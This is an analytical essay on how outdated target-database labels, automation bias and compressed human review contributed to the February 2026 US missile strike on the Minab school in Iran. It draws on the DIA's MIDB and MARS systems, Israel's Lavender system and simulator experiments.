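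Tenet testified that the DIA and the mapping agency had since set up procedures for making critical database updates quickly, and that officials were strengthening the procedures for selecting and validating targets and giving more priority to keeping databases current. US agencies were also to report whenever a foreign embassy moved or a new one was built, and in future conflicts Washington would ask other governments where their facilities were. This is workable for embassies, which are few and have governments eager to supply an address. Schools are far more numerous, and American officials rarely have a reason to visit one in a hostile country. Hamre also suggested that target folders should describe how analysts had located a building, with stricter standards for urban offices. This would help with wrong positions, but to help with outdated labels, the folders would also need to record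 how and when somebody established what the building was for.

### Why function is harder to see than shape

Some sites are recognisable because their use requires particular structures. Hamre gave oil refineries and railway switching yards as examples of targets that stand out in a picture, unlike office buildings in a large city. He was talking about locating targets, but the same contrast applies to identifying them. A refinery needs tanks and distillation columns, which would have to be removed before it could become a school. But the same two-storey block could serve as a storehouse, a school, a clinic or a barracks, and a satellite image from overhead shows mostly the roof.

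The evidence that distinguishes a school from a military building is often small, at ground level, or brief. It might be a sign over a door, or children in a yard for twenty minutes between lessons, whom a satellite passing during class would miss.

Some signs of civilian use are visible from above, such as the play areas painted on asphalt that The New York Times found in images of the Minab school. They still need interpretation, since a barracks may have a sports field too. An analyst who already believes that a compound is military can explain most of what a school adds to it as part of a military site. Albergotti reports that US officials missed subtle changes in the satellite images of the Minab site. The absence of such signs is also only weak evidence that a building is not civilian, since the embassy had no visible flags.

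Information about a building's shape and its function can go out of date at different times. If a new photograph shows that a building labelled a storehouse is still standing and unchanged, an analyst can reasonably record its position as current. But the label may come from a report written ten years ago. If the record has only one "last updated" field, the date of the new photograph makes the old label look current too.

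### A simple model of ageing

The share of records that are out of date depends on how often sites change use and how long ago somebody last checked. Suppose that a fraction *r* of sites changes use each year, at a steady rate and independently of one another. Divide each year into *n* short intervals. A site has a chance of 1 − r/n of getting through one interval unchanged, and over *t* years it must get through *nt* of them. As the intervals become shorter, the combined chance, (1 − r/n)^(nt), approaches e^(−rt). The chance that a record of age *t* is outdated is what remains:

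P(outdated) = 1 − e^(−rt)

If 1% of sites change use each year, about 6.8% of seven-year-old records (1 − e^(−0.07)), or 68 in 1,000, would describe a use that has since changed. The result depends heavily on the 1% rate, as the table shows, and that rate is an illustration, not an estimate. No measured rate for military sites appears to be public.

| Sites changing use each year | Outdated after 1 year | Outdated after 7 years | Outdated after 20 years |
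|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 68 | 181 |
| 3% | 30 | 189 | 451 |
| 5% | 49 | 295 | 632 |

*Outdated records per 1,000, under invented rates of change.*

Most of these changes would not put civilians at risk. A storehouse that becomes a barracks has an outdated record but may still be a lawful target. If one change in ten (another invented figure) turned a military site into a civilian one, the 68 outdated records would include about seven such sites. The model cannot be used to identify them, so staff would have to check all 1,000 records to find them.

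Real buildings also don't change use at a steady rate or independently of one another. When a navy gives up part of a base, several buildings change use in the same year, and their records all become wrong together. A fast-growing town probably converts old military land sooner than a remote one does. The model is most useful for showing the effect of *t*, which a military can control. If staff rechecked records in rotation, so that the records' ages were spread evenly between zero and seven years, about 34 in 1,000 would be outdated at any moment, half as many as when all are seven years old.

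The record's age, *t*, resets to zero only when somebody establishes the building's function again. Opening the file, correcting a spelling or measuring the coordinates more exactly does not reset it.

Some records have gone much longer than seven years without an update. Manson reported in June 2026, citing a former senior intelligence official, that in the mid-2010s some target data for low-priority areas such as Syria was 10 to 20 years out of date. Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017, as relations with North Korea deteriorated, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old targets there, and the essential information alone took more than a year. The New York Times reports that the DIA had also historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

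These delays follow from how the work is organised. A former senior defence official, quoted in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that specialists designate a building as a target years in advance, under several layers of oversight. Once the building is in the database, it may go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike. This is a sensible way to save effort in peacetime, since most targets are never attacked, but it means that thousands of old records can need checking in the few weeks before a war. Checking the records for North Korea took over a year.

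Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on precision warfare and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common during operations. He added that an image and the initial intelligence are only a targeter's starting point. He was speaking about images rather than labels, but labels are often based on old images.

### MIDB and its delayed replacement

The DIA maintains its target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), still largely by hand. It holds what the Pentagon calls foundational military intelligence, meaning basic information about other countries' forces and infrastructure.

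The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined MIDB while reviewing plans to replace it. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) found that the database could no longer meet demand. It lacked room for all the information that forces needed, and it could not use machine learning or automation. It was also connected to hundreds of intelligence, planning and operations tools, including the programs the joint force uses for targeting, so an outdated entry can spread to many of them.

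Only certain organisations, which GAO calls "producers", may write or update MIDB records in a given subject area. They include the military services' intelligence centres and the combatant commands. GAO lists the NGA, which examines satellite images, as a "contributor" that supplies source material. An image analyst who notices that a building has changed may therefore depend on someone in another organisation to update the record.

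The analysts' own tools make this handover harder. Manson reports that at least two databases in which analysts record observations from images have never been linked to MIDB. An analyst noted in one such tool in 2019 that the Minab site had become a school. The military had information that was missing from its target database, much as American officials in 1999 knew the embassy's address. In the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, the Pentagon calls for everyone involved to share standardised target intelligence instead of relying on local databases. It also acknowledges that no single solution has yet emerged, according to Manson, who saw the unpublished text.

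The planned replacement is the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS. The DIA began developing it in 2018 to take in far more data, including public sources, and to automate much of the work. GAO expected it to remedy MIDB's "long-standing deficiencies", but its completion date kept slipping. ExecutiveGov (2023) reported that the DIA's director, Scott Berrier, expected full capability in 2025. The head of the programme office later gave a date of early 2026, after which MIDB would be retired, according to Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. In mid-2026 The Decoder described the transition as years behind schedule. The delay was also bad for MIDB, because the DIA had planned only limited software improvements to it while waiting for MARS.

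MARS could record changes on the ground sooner, but it will not necessarily correct existing records. Berrier said that MARS "takes everything that's in MIDB" and adds modern tools to it. If that includes outdated labels, a storehouse that became a school years ago will enter the new system as a storehouse, and a person or a program will still have to detect the error.

The DIA intends to let anyone in the defence intelligence community add or update records in MARS. An image analyst could then correct a label directly, without having to hand the correction to someone else. Letting more people edit would bring in corrections that tight control keeps out, but it would also let in new errors. GAO warned that it was unclear how the agency would check the quality of all those records in good time. The auditors also judged in 2020 that the technology for automating the work was immature, though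 advances in AI have probably made that judgement out of date.

GAO formally recommended a comprehensive plan for consulting the organisations that would use MARS, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence agreed. This recommendation was much narrower than the list of problems above. The audit concerned the new system's development, so it gives no figure for how many MIDB records were outdated.

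Better software would also need people to act on what it finds. Tenet told Congress in 1999 that managers often cut database work first when resources were tight, and that staff widely saw it as unrewarding. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said in 2026 that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the job. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

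### How software carries an old label forward

An outdated paper record misleads whoever reads it, but once software imports the record, its label can affect how the system handles everything else it receives about that place. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems "amplify and institutionalize existing failures" even where they did not create the faulty intelligence. Albergotti, by contrast, reports that AI would be unlikely to make the Minab error. The two views may concern different uses of AI. A model that examines a new image without knowing the old label might well spot a playground, which is harder for a system that starts from the label.

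Maven's method is unpublished, so the errors described below are ones that any system combining intelligence can make, not findings about Maven.

Suppose the software starts from the record and gives a 95% chance that the building is a storehouse, which is odds of 19 to 1. A drone then films a crowd arriving on foot one morning. Suppose such a crowd is eight times as likely at a school as at a storehouse. The odds fall to 19 to 8, and the probability of a storehouse falls to about 70%. A second, independent observation of the same strength would lower it to 23%, and the system should then change the label. But if the software saves only the most likely label and resets the probability to 95% each time, each new observation lowers it only to 70%, and the label never changes as long as the observations arrive one at a time.

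The old label can also bias an earlier step, the interpretation of new observations. An analyst who reads "naval storehouse" in the record may take the morning crowd for dock workers, and a language model that summarises the file could do the same. The observation then counts as neutral, or even as support for the old label, so the estimated odds that the label is correct don't fall.

A nearby military site can also make a civilian building look military. Suppose a school stands next to a working naval base, and the military intercepts a radio signal that it can locate only to within 200 metres, an area that covers both. If the software assigns the signal to every building in the compound, it wrongly counts the base's activity as evidence of military activity at the school. Vehicle traffic on a shared road can have the same effect. The base would produce the signal and the traffic whatever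 the school was used for, so neither should change the estimated odds that the school is a military site. The risk is greatest where the old record treats the whole compound as one site, because the data then doesn't show where the base ends.

False corroboration occurs when several copies of one record look like independent confirmation. It can be the hardest of these errors to notice, because each copy seems to strengthen the case. Copies can accumulate without anyone being careless. The official quoted by RSN described target databases as being built in Maven, while other accounts place the authoritative records in MIDB. If both are right, the same label exists in at least two places. A planning tool and an analyst's summary written from the original record may also contain it.

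The earlier example of three matching reports used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating odds on new evidence. The odds that the building was a storehouse were 64 to 1 if the reports were independent, but only 4 to 1 if two of them had copied the first. A copy would contain the word "storehouse" whatever the building is today, so it should not change the odds.

The inflated figure does its damage when fresh evidence arrives. Take the morning crowd again, which is eight times as likely at a school:

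| | Odds of a storehouse before | Odds after the new evidence | Probability of a storehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies recognised as copies | 4 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Copies counted as independent | 64 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

One good observation is enough to make "school" the more likely answer if the system counts the copies as a single record. If it counts them three times, the same observation barely changes the estimate, and the building would still look very much like a storehouse to an operator.

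The circular review before the Belgrade strike was an extreme case of this. Comparing the target sheet with the database was bound to produce a match, so the match gave reviewers no new evidence, but they took it as confirmation. Software can repeat such a comparison across thousands of records in seconds, but it will find very few discrepancies if the records all come from the same source.

A system could avoid the error by recording where and when each label originated, but somebody has to supply that history. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data", according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. If the people who maintain the records do not pass on their age and origin, the officer who approves a strike may see several matching entries and have no way of telling that they all come from one original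 entry.

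## What a human approver can check in the time available

Officials often answer concerns about targeting software by saying that a person makes the decision. Admiral Cooper said so in March 2026. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision to strike the Minab school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both may be right, but having the authority to approve a strike does not mean that person could have discovered that the building was a school.

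Review is meaningful if the approver can see the source and date of the evidence, obtain independent evidence, and refuse without penalty. An officer reviewing the storehouse would need to see that the label "naval storehouse" came from an analyst's reading of a seven-year-old satellite image. If the screen shows only the label and a score of 95%, the officer has no particular reason to doubt the label.

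Independent evidence must come from outside the original record and must be different if the building is a school. Recent drone video or a call to an analyst who follows the town could qualify, but a second database that copied the original label would not. Getting this evidence is usually the slowest part of a review, because other people may have to collect it.

Refusing without penalty means a doubtful target goes back for more work and nobody holds the delay against the officer. If officers have to justify every refusal to a superior but never explain an approval, doubtful targets will tend to be approved. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, since a signature doesn't show whether the officer had doubts.

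Suppose an officer approves a strike after seeing only the target's label, coordinates and priority. The officer has decided, perhaps after careful thought, that a naval storehouse is worth a missile today. But an analyst identified the building as a storehouse years ago, and nobody has reconsidered it since. It is therefore true that a human decided to attack, but misleading to imply that the officer also checked what the building was. The approval step still has some value, because the officer might notice an unsuitable weapon or friendly troops nearby.

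Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears approval could become "a mere formality". Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that putting a human in the loop is not a solution, and that militaries need to design the whole decision process around the weaknesses of both people and machines.

### A thousand targets in a day

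The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. If twenty people divided the targets among themselves, each would have about 29 minutes per target. Keeping twenty people working around the clock would take forty reviewers on 12-hour shifts.

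Extra staff help only where they can divide the work. If one commander personally approves every target, that commander still has 86 seconds for each, no matter how many analysts prepare the files.

In 86 seconds, an officer could probably read a short summary and notice an old date, if the screen showed one. In 29 minutes, the officer could also open the target folder, compare old and new satellite images, and search other databases for the site. Getting another agency to collect new evidence would usually take longer. To spend four hours on each of the 1,000 targets, the force would need about 167 reviewers working at any moment.

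This arithmetic does not account for the possibility that reviewers examined planned targets weeks earlier. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the first strikes followed "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning". If twenty reviewers had worked eight hours a day for sixty days before the war, they could have spent 9.6 hours on each of the 1,000 targets, and the 86 seconds would be only the time for a final check.

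A short final check can be enough if someone recently established what the building is used for and the officer only has to ask what has changed since. The check is much weaker if the earlier reviewers spent their 9.6 hours on weapons, aimpoints and military value and assumed the old label was correct. Planners also reportedly added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, which left less time to review them.

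The pace of strikes fell sharply after the first day. Central Command reported striking more than 1,250 targets in the first two days (WDEF, *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*), 5,000 in the first ten (Mobility Engineering Technology, *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*), and more than 11,000 by 28 March (CENTCOM, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026). Klare cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 for the first 38 days. The table shows how long twenty reviewers could have spent on each target, based on these rounded totals.

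| Period of the war | Targets struck | Average per day | Time per target, twenty reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 29 minutes |
| Day 2 | 250 | 250 | 115 minutes |
| Days 3–10 | 3,750 | 469 | 61 minutes |
| Days 11–29 | 6,000 | 316 | 91 minutes |
| Days 30–38 | 2,000 | 222 | 130 minutes |

The figure of twenty reviewers is an assumption, since the Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets. Daily averages also don't show the busier hours. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) reports about 900 American and Israeli strikes combined in the first 12 hours.

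Reviewers had more time for each of the later targets during the war, but those targets may have had less preparation before it. Planners would normally use their best-prepared targets first. By July, Cooper had told Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report cited in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A target that analysts found in the third week could not have gone through years of peacetime planning, so the time available during the war mattered more.

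### Twenty seconds per name

The shortest reported approval times come from Gaza. An Israeli intelligence source told Yuval Abraham that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each person marked by Lavender, the system that scores people as likely militants, before authorising a bombing. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), an excerpt from Abraham's investigation, says this was just to make sure the target was male. The source described the human role as a "rubber stamp". Another intelligence source told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", as quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

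A 20-second check of a target's sex could remove a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but it would pass nearly every man marked by mistake. Checking all 37,000 people on Lavender's reported list this way would take one analyst about 206 hours, or five working weeks, while spending an hour on each would take more than 18 years. The army did not necessarily bomb everyone on the list, so these figures only show the scale of the task.

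The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. A spokesman quoted by UPI (2024) said that every target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander, in addition to the independent analysis that the army says it requires. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) said that an analyst may not rely on Lavender alone to identify someone as a target, and that for a building suggested by the Gospel, the analyst must examine the underlying sources and, where relevant, additional information.

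As written, these rules largely provide for the first two parts of meaningful review. But the IDF gives no minimum time for examining a target and does not explain what happens to an analyst who rejects many suggestions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and asks whether a second stage of analysis and vetting took place before targets reached strike planners. The rules may have required this stage, and officers under pressure may have skipped it.

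The 20-second figure is disputed. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, notes that Abraham's sources are unnamed and that Fortune could not verify their accounts. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the early reports of approval within seconds were "likely incorrect", citing a later Washington Post investigation. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, the commanders made the most important decision when they set that level, before anyone reviewed an individual name. The IDF could settle much of the dispute by publishing its review times and rejection rates.

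### What experiments show about automation bias

Even an approver with enough time may not use it well because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or to miss what it fails to flag. Researchers call it an error of commission when an officer accepts the label "storehouse" despite a visible playground, and an error of omission when the officer never looks for a playground because the software raised no warning.

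Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. They had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator by following a moving circle with a joystick, reporting waypoints and watching gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

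Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges contradicted it.

But the aid improved overall performance. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives average scores of 88.7 correct responses to the 100 events with the aid and 83.7 without it. A commander who saw only these totals would reasonably prefer the aid, even though it made people much worse at catching the events it missed. The students with the aid did not find the work any easier, and they were no better at the joystick task.

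Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Telling them that they must verify the aid's directions did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each direction or adding a second person. Training that explained the two kinds of error helped somewhat. Students who received it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second person also had multiplication problems to solve, so the result for pairs applies best to a colleague who is busy with other work, as a second officer may be on the first night of a war.

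Professional pilots made similar errors in simulators. Aviation Today reports that virtually all the pilots in one trial shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they later said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" signs that had not been there. An officer could therefore sincerely remember checking a target against evidence that never appeared on the screen. In the same study, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors.

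Newer experiments use a task closer to targeting. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each image. Most then received advice, right or wrong at random, that the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and participants could change their answers. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures measure reliance on the advice rather than mistakes, because switching was sometimes the right choice.

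In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had taken it in 2022. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages appear to count trials with correct advice in the total. When the researchers modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

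Both groups were recorded as rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure probably exaggerates distrust. The researchers counted anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice and, judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included people whose first answer already matched it. The figure is therefore weak evidence that distrust is a much bigger problem than excessive trust.

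The results are encouraging about cadets, although they do not show that military training caused the difference. The test did not measure errors of omission. It also cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, because the shorter limit came with images that showed less of the aircraft. In the trials used to measure automation bias, participants could check the advice against the picture, but an officer reviewing the storehouse may have only a picture of its roof.

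The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but an approver might wrongly place the same trust in a 95% confidence score attached to an outdated label.

Automation bias can be hard to diagnose after the fact. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter and that the crew deferred to the system. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the airliner correctly and that the crew rejected its output. Because the accounts disagree about how Aegis identified the airliner, the case is poor evidence for either view.

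Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. Suppose, as in the earlier model of ageing, that seven entries in a list of 1,000 are civilian sites with outdated military labels (an invented figure). If twenty reviewers check 50 entries each, any one reviewer has about a 70% chance of seeing no such error all day. Each correct entry gives the reviewer another reason to trust the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving a target list could therefore make reviewers less likely to notice the mistakes that remain.

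### Does faster software leave more time for review?

There is a good case that software could improve review. The IDF argues that such software organises information more efficiently and so lets people concentrate on assessment and verification. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions.

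Drew Cukor estimated that before Maven, people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software halved the collection time, the same staff could spend 51.5% of their time on analysis, about 17 times as much as before. Each target would receive 17 times the attention only if the number of targets stayed roughly the same.

In practice, the number of targets rose. Kochavi's figures for the Gospel, 100 targets in a day compared with about 50 a year previously, imply a peak rate about 730 times the old one. Even if software had eliminated data collection, the share of time spent on analysis could have grown only from Cukor's 3% to 100%, about a 33-fold increase. At the peak rate, each target would then have received less than 5% of its former analysis time unless the army added analysts. This is only a rough guide because it combines an American estimate with an Israeli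 peak rate, but it shows how easily higher output can use up the time saved.

American commanders also seem to have used much of the saved time to move faster. According to WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says*, Cooper said AI tools shortened processes that used to take hours and praised them for helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them. He gave no review times, and the number of targets struck does not show how carefully anyone checked them. Still, no public evidence shows that commanders gave each target more review time than before.

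RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* points out that cross-checking by several people would occupy many analysts and cancel at least some of the efficiency gained from AI. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that since the Minab strike, Central Command has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before approval, and Maven has become able to flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence. These changes show that commanders can use the software to check old labels if they choose to.

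The value of speed also depends on the target. A storehouse, unlike a mobile launcher, will still be there tomorrow. A commander may have good reason to strike some fixed sites in the first wave, before the enemy moves people or equipment out of them. For many others, taking a day to check an old label would make little military difference.

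## The strike on the school in Minab, February 2026

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood in Minab, a city in southern Iran about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. Its two-storey building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the building with children inside. US target data still described the school as a military site.

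Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The site's history is better established because several news organisations have traced it in satellite images.

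### The site from 2013 to 2025

In 2013 the building and the base shared one compound. By about 2016 a wall divided them and they had separate entrances, and later images show a school.

| Date of image | What it shows |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the naval base on a single site |
| 2015 to early 2016 | A wall between them, and separate entrances |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
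| 2022 | New walls separating a medical clinic from the buildings around it |
| December 2025 | People who appear to be playing in the schoolyard |

The dates for the wall, entrances, play area and clinic come from the Washington Post's analysis, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The New York Times dates the fencing to between 2013 and 2016, and found that the watchtowers near the building were gone and the school had three new public entrances. The description of the 2018 image comes from Erfan, whose openly partisan newsletter summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The 2013 and December 2025 images appear in a CNN report summarised by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026). Officials briefed on the Pentagon inquiry could not tell The New York Times exactly when the school had opened.

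The school had been only partly separated from the base, and the news agency AP found that both still lay inside the same outer wall. It was one of more than 30 schools of that name, set up for families close to the IRGC or other state institutions. Some pupils were the children of officers who worked next door, and others were local children with no such connection. The school was a civilian site despite these ties, but an analyst who glanced at the compound from above could have taken it for a single base.

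An internet search would have corrected that impression. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school even in Iranian business listings.

### The morning of 28 February

The strike took place on a Saturday, the start of the Iranian school week. US officials said strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). When news of these strikes reached the school, teachers began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing, AP reports.

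Accounts of when the missiles hit differ by more than half an hour. The provincial governor said 10.45. An injured teacher quoted by Airwars (2026) put the first explosion at about 11.16. Abdollah Karyanipak, a father who lost two sons, told the Washington Post that he arrived at about 11.20 and was waiting outside when the attack began. The first reports appeared on social media shortly after 11.30. The later time fits the teacher's and father's accounts and the social media reports better, and would mean that the missiles struck about an hour after the closure announcement, while some children were still waiting for their parents.

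The number of missiles is also uncertain. Reuters (2026) reported that Iranian officials said two hit in quick succession. A UN fact-finding mission also counted two. Iran's education ministry said there were three, and Just Security describes a third that probably landed nearby. Karyanipak heard three or four explosions, but some may have come from neighbouring buildings, since AP's analysis of satellite images found damage to at least five buildings in the compound. A Red Crescent doctor quoted by Airwars said that staff moved a group of pupils into the prayer room for protection after the first missile, and that the second hit that area.

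The missiles were almost certainly American. A video geolocated by the investigative group Bellingcat shows a Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, striking the base beside the school. The video does not show the school, but munitions experts who examined photographs of missile fragments for NBC News and CNN found the fragments consistent with Tomahawk parts. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, and Israel denied any role.

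President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Within a week, the military's own early review pointed to the United States, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, which cites three unnamed sources. The Yeshiva World reports that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but by late September the military had not formally accepted responsibility.

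An American missile could have missed a neighbouring target or hit the building that planners had chosen. One person told the Washington Post that the school building was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but could not say whether the missile had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. The New York Times reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had labelled the school building a military target, and the newspaper's visual investigation found damage typical of a precision strike. A miss looks unlikely because at least two missiles reportedly hit the same building.

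### How many people died

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The table gives the main figures.

| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in a version CNN reported | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials, to The New York Times in March | At least 175 | Most |
| The prosecutor of Minab County, in April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, updated in October | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
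| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives a death toll of 182, the sum of 168 children and 14 adults. But when the prosecutor announced the final toll of 156, he described 168 as the total number of deaths previously reported. If 168 was originally the total, some later reports mistook it for the number of children and counted the adults twice.

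The prosecutor counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old foetus. Of the pupils, 73 were boys and 47 were girls, although Iranian officials had said in Geneva that most of the dead children were girls. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls above.

The Airwars count is the most useful because it lists the dead by name, so readers can compare it with other lists. Airwars has revised its figure as evidence arrived, but a passage in the same record still gives a minimum of 152. The UN mission's figures, as reported by EconoTimes, match those of Airwars exactly. The mission may have used some of the same sources, so the match is weaker confirmation than an independent count would be. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) had already matched some reported names with details on body bags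 and caskets.

Some uncertainty about the death toll will probably remain. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first, and searchers never found the remains of one seven-year-old, Makan Nasiri. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out. Its government then made the figure of 168 a political symbol, and its negotiators with Washington called their team "Minab 168", so officials had a reason to keep using the number after the prosecutor lowered it.

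### How the old label survived

Reports differ on how the target was recorded. The Washington Post's source said officials had identified the building as a factory. The Decoder describes the earlier classification as a naval facility, and EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, as an IRGC facility. These descriptions may come from different fields in one record, or from separate records for the compound and the building.

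The school's complex may have included a factory. The Iranian news agency ISNA, quoted by Airwars, said that it contained a furniture and appliance works, a clinic, a car wash and a car repair shop. An analyst could have mistakenly put the factory's label on the school next to it. This is speculation, but if it happened, the error in the Minab record came partly from confusing two neighbouring buildings and not only from outdated data.

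The best-documented chance to correct the record came in 2019, when an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, and the information never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. An anonymous US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years earlier, but that the discovery did not spread far enough among staffs and agencies. The official said target developers did not know the building was a school.

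Senator Tim Kaine raised the 2019 concern in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, but he attributes it to public reporting, so the letter does not independently confirm it (Kaine, 2026). Nobody has published the note, and press reports describe it in slightly different terms. The wording matters because an analyst who reported only that new walls had appeared would have given a colleague a reason to look at the site without identifying it as a school.

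The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, but it does not say what those reviews covered. A reviewer who measures a building's coordinates or chooses a weapon for it can do that job properly without checking who uses the building.

The age of the imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to early 2019. By then the wall was at least three years old, and the 2018 image already showed a football pitch and painted walls. If planners had an image from 2019, it showed a school. Either nobody examined it to check how the building was used, or the person who did saw what the label had led them to expect. Xinhua's summary of CNN says that some Iranian targets, including the school, were based on information that was a decade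 old. That could refer to the label, with the newer image attached later, but even an image from 2016 would have shown the fence.

The school may not have been the only such mistake. AP's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that other targets hit the same day also had features visible from the air that could have identified them as civilian. This makes it harder to treat Minab as an isolated error in one building's record, though AP does not show that the records for the other targets were outdated.

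The no-strike list did not prevent the strike either. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told AP that staff there knew the list was out of date, and that cuts under Hegseth stopped his office's work on updating it. Bryant is one of the few people to discuss these failures under his own name. He was describing the list in general, and it is not publicly known whether the school was ever on it.

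### The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

In the last weeks before the war, analysts at Central Command and the intelligence agencies had to update many old records. According to Xinhua's summary of CNN's 7 July report, senior Pentagon officials were pressing junior officers to supply targets quickly, and the analysts began with the targets they considered most important, such as missile launchers and aircraft that could threaten US forces. Many lower-priority records, including the one for the school, were still out of date when the war began.

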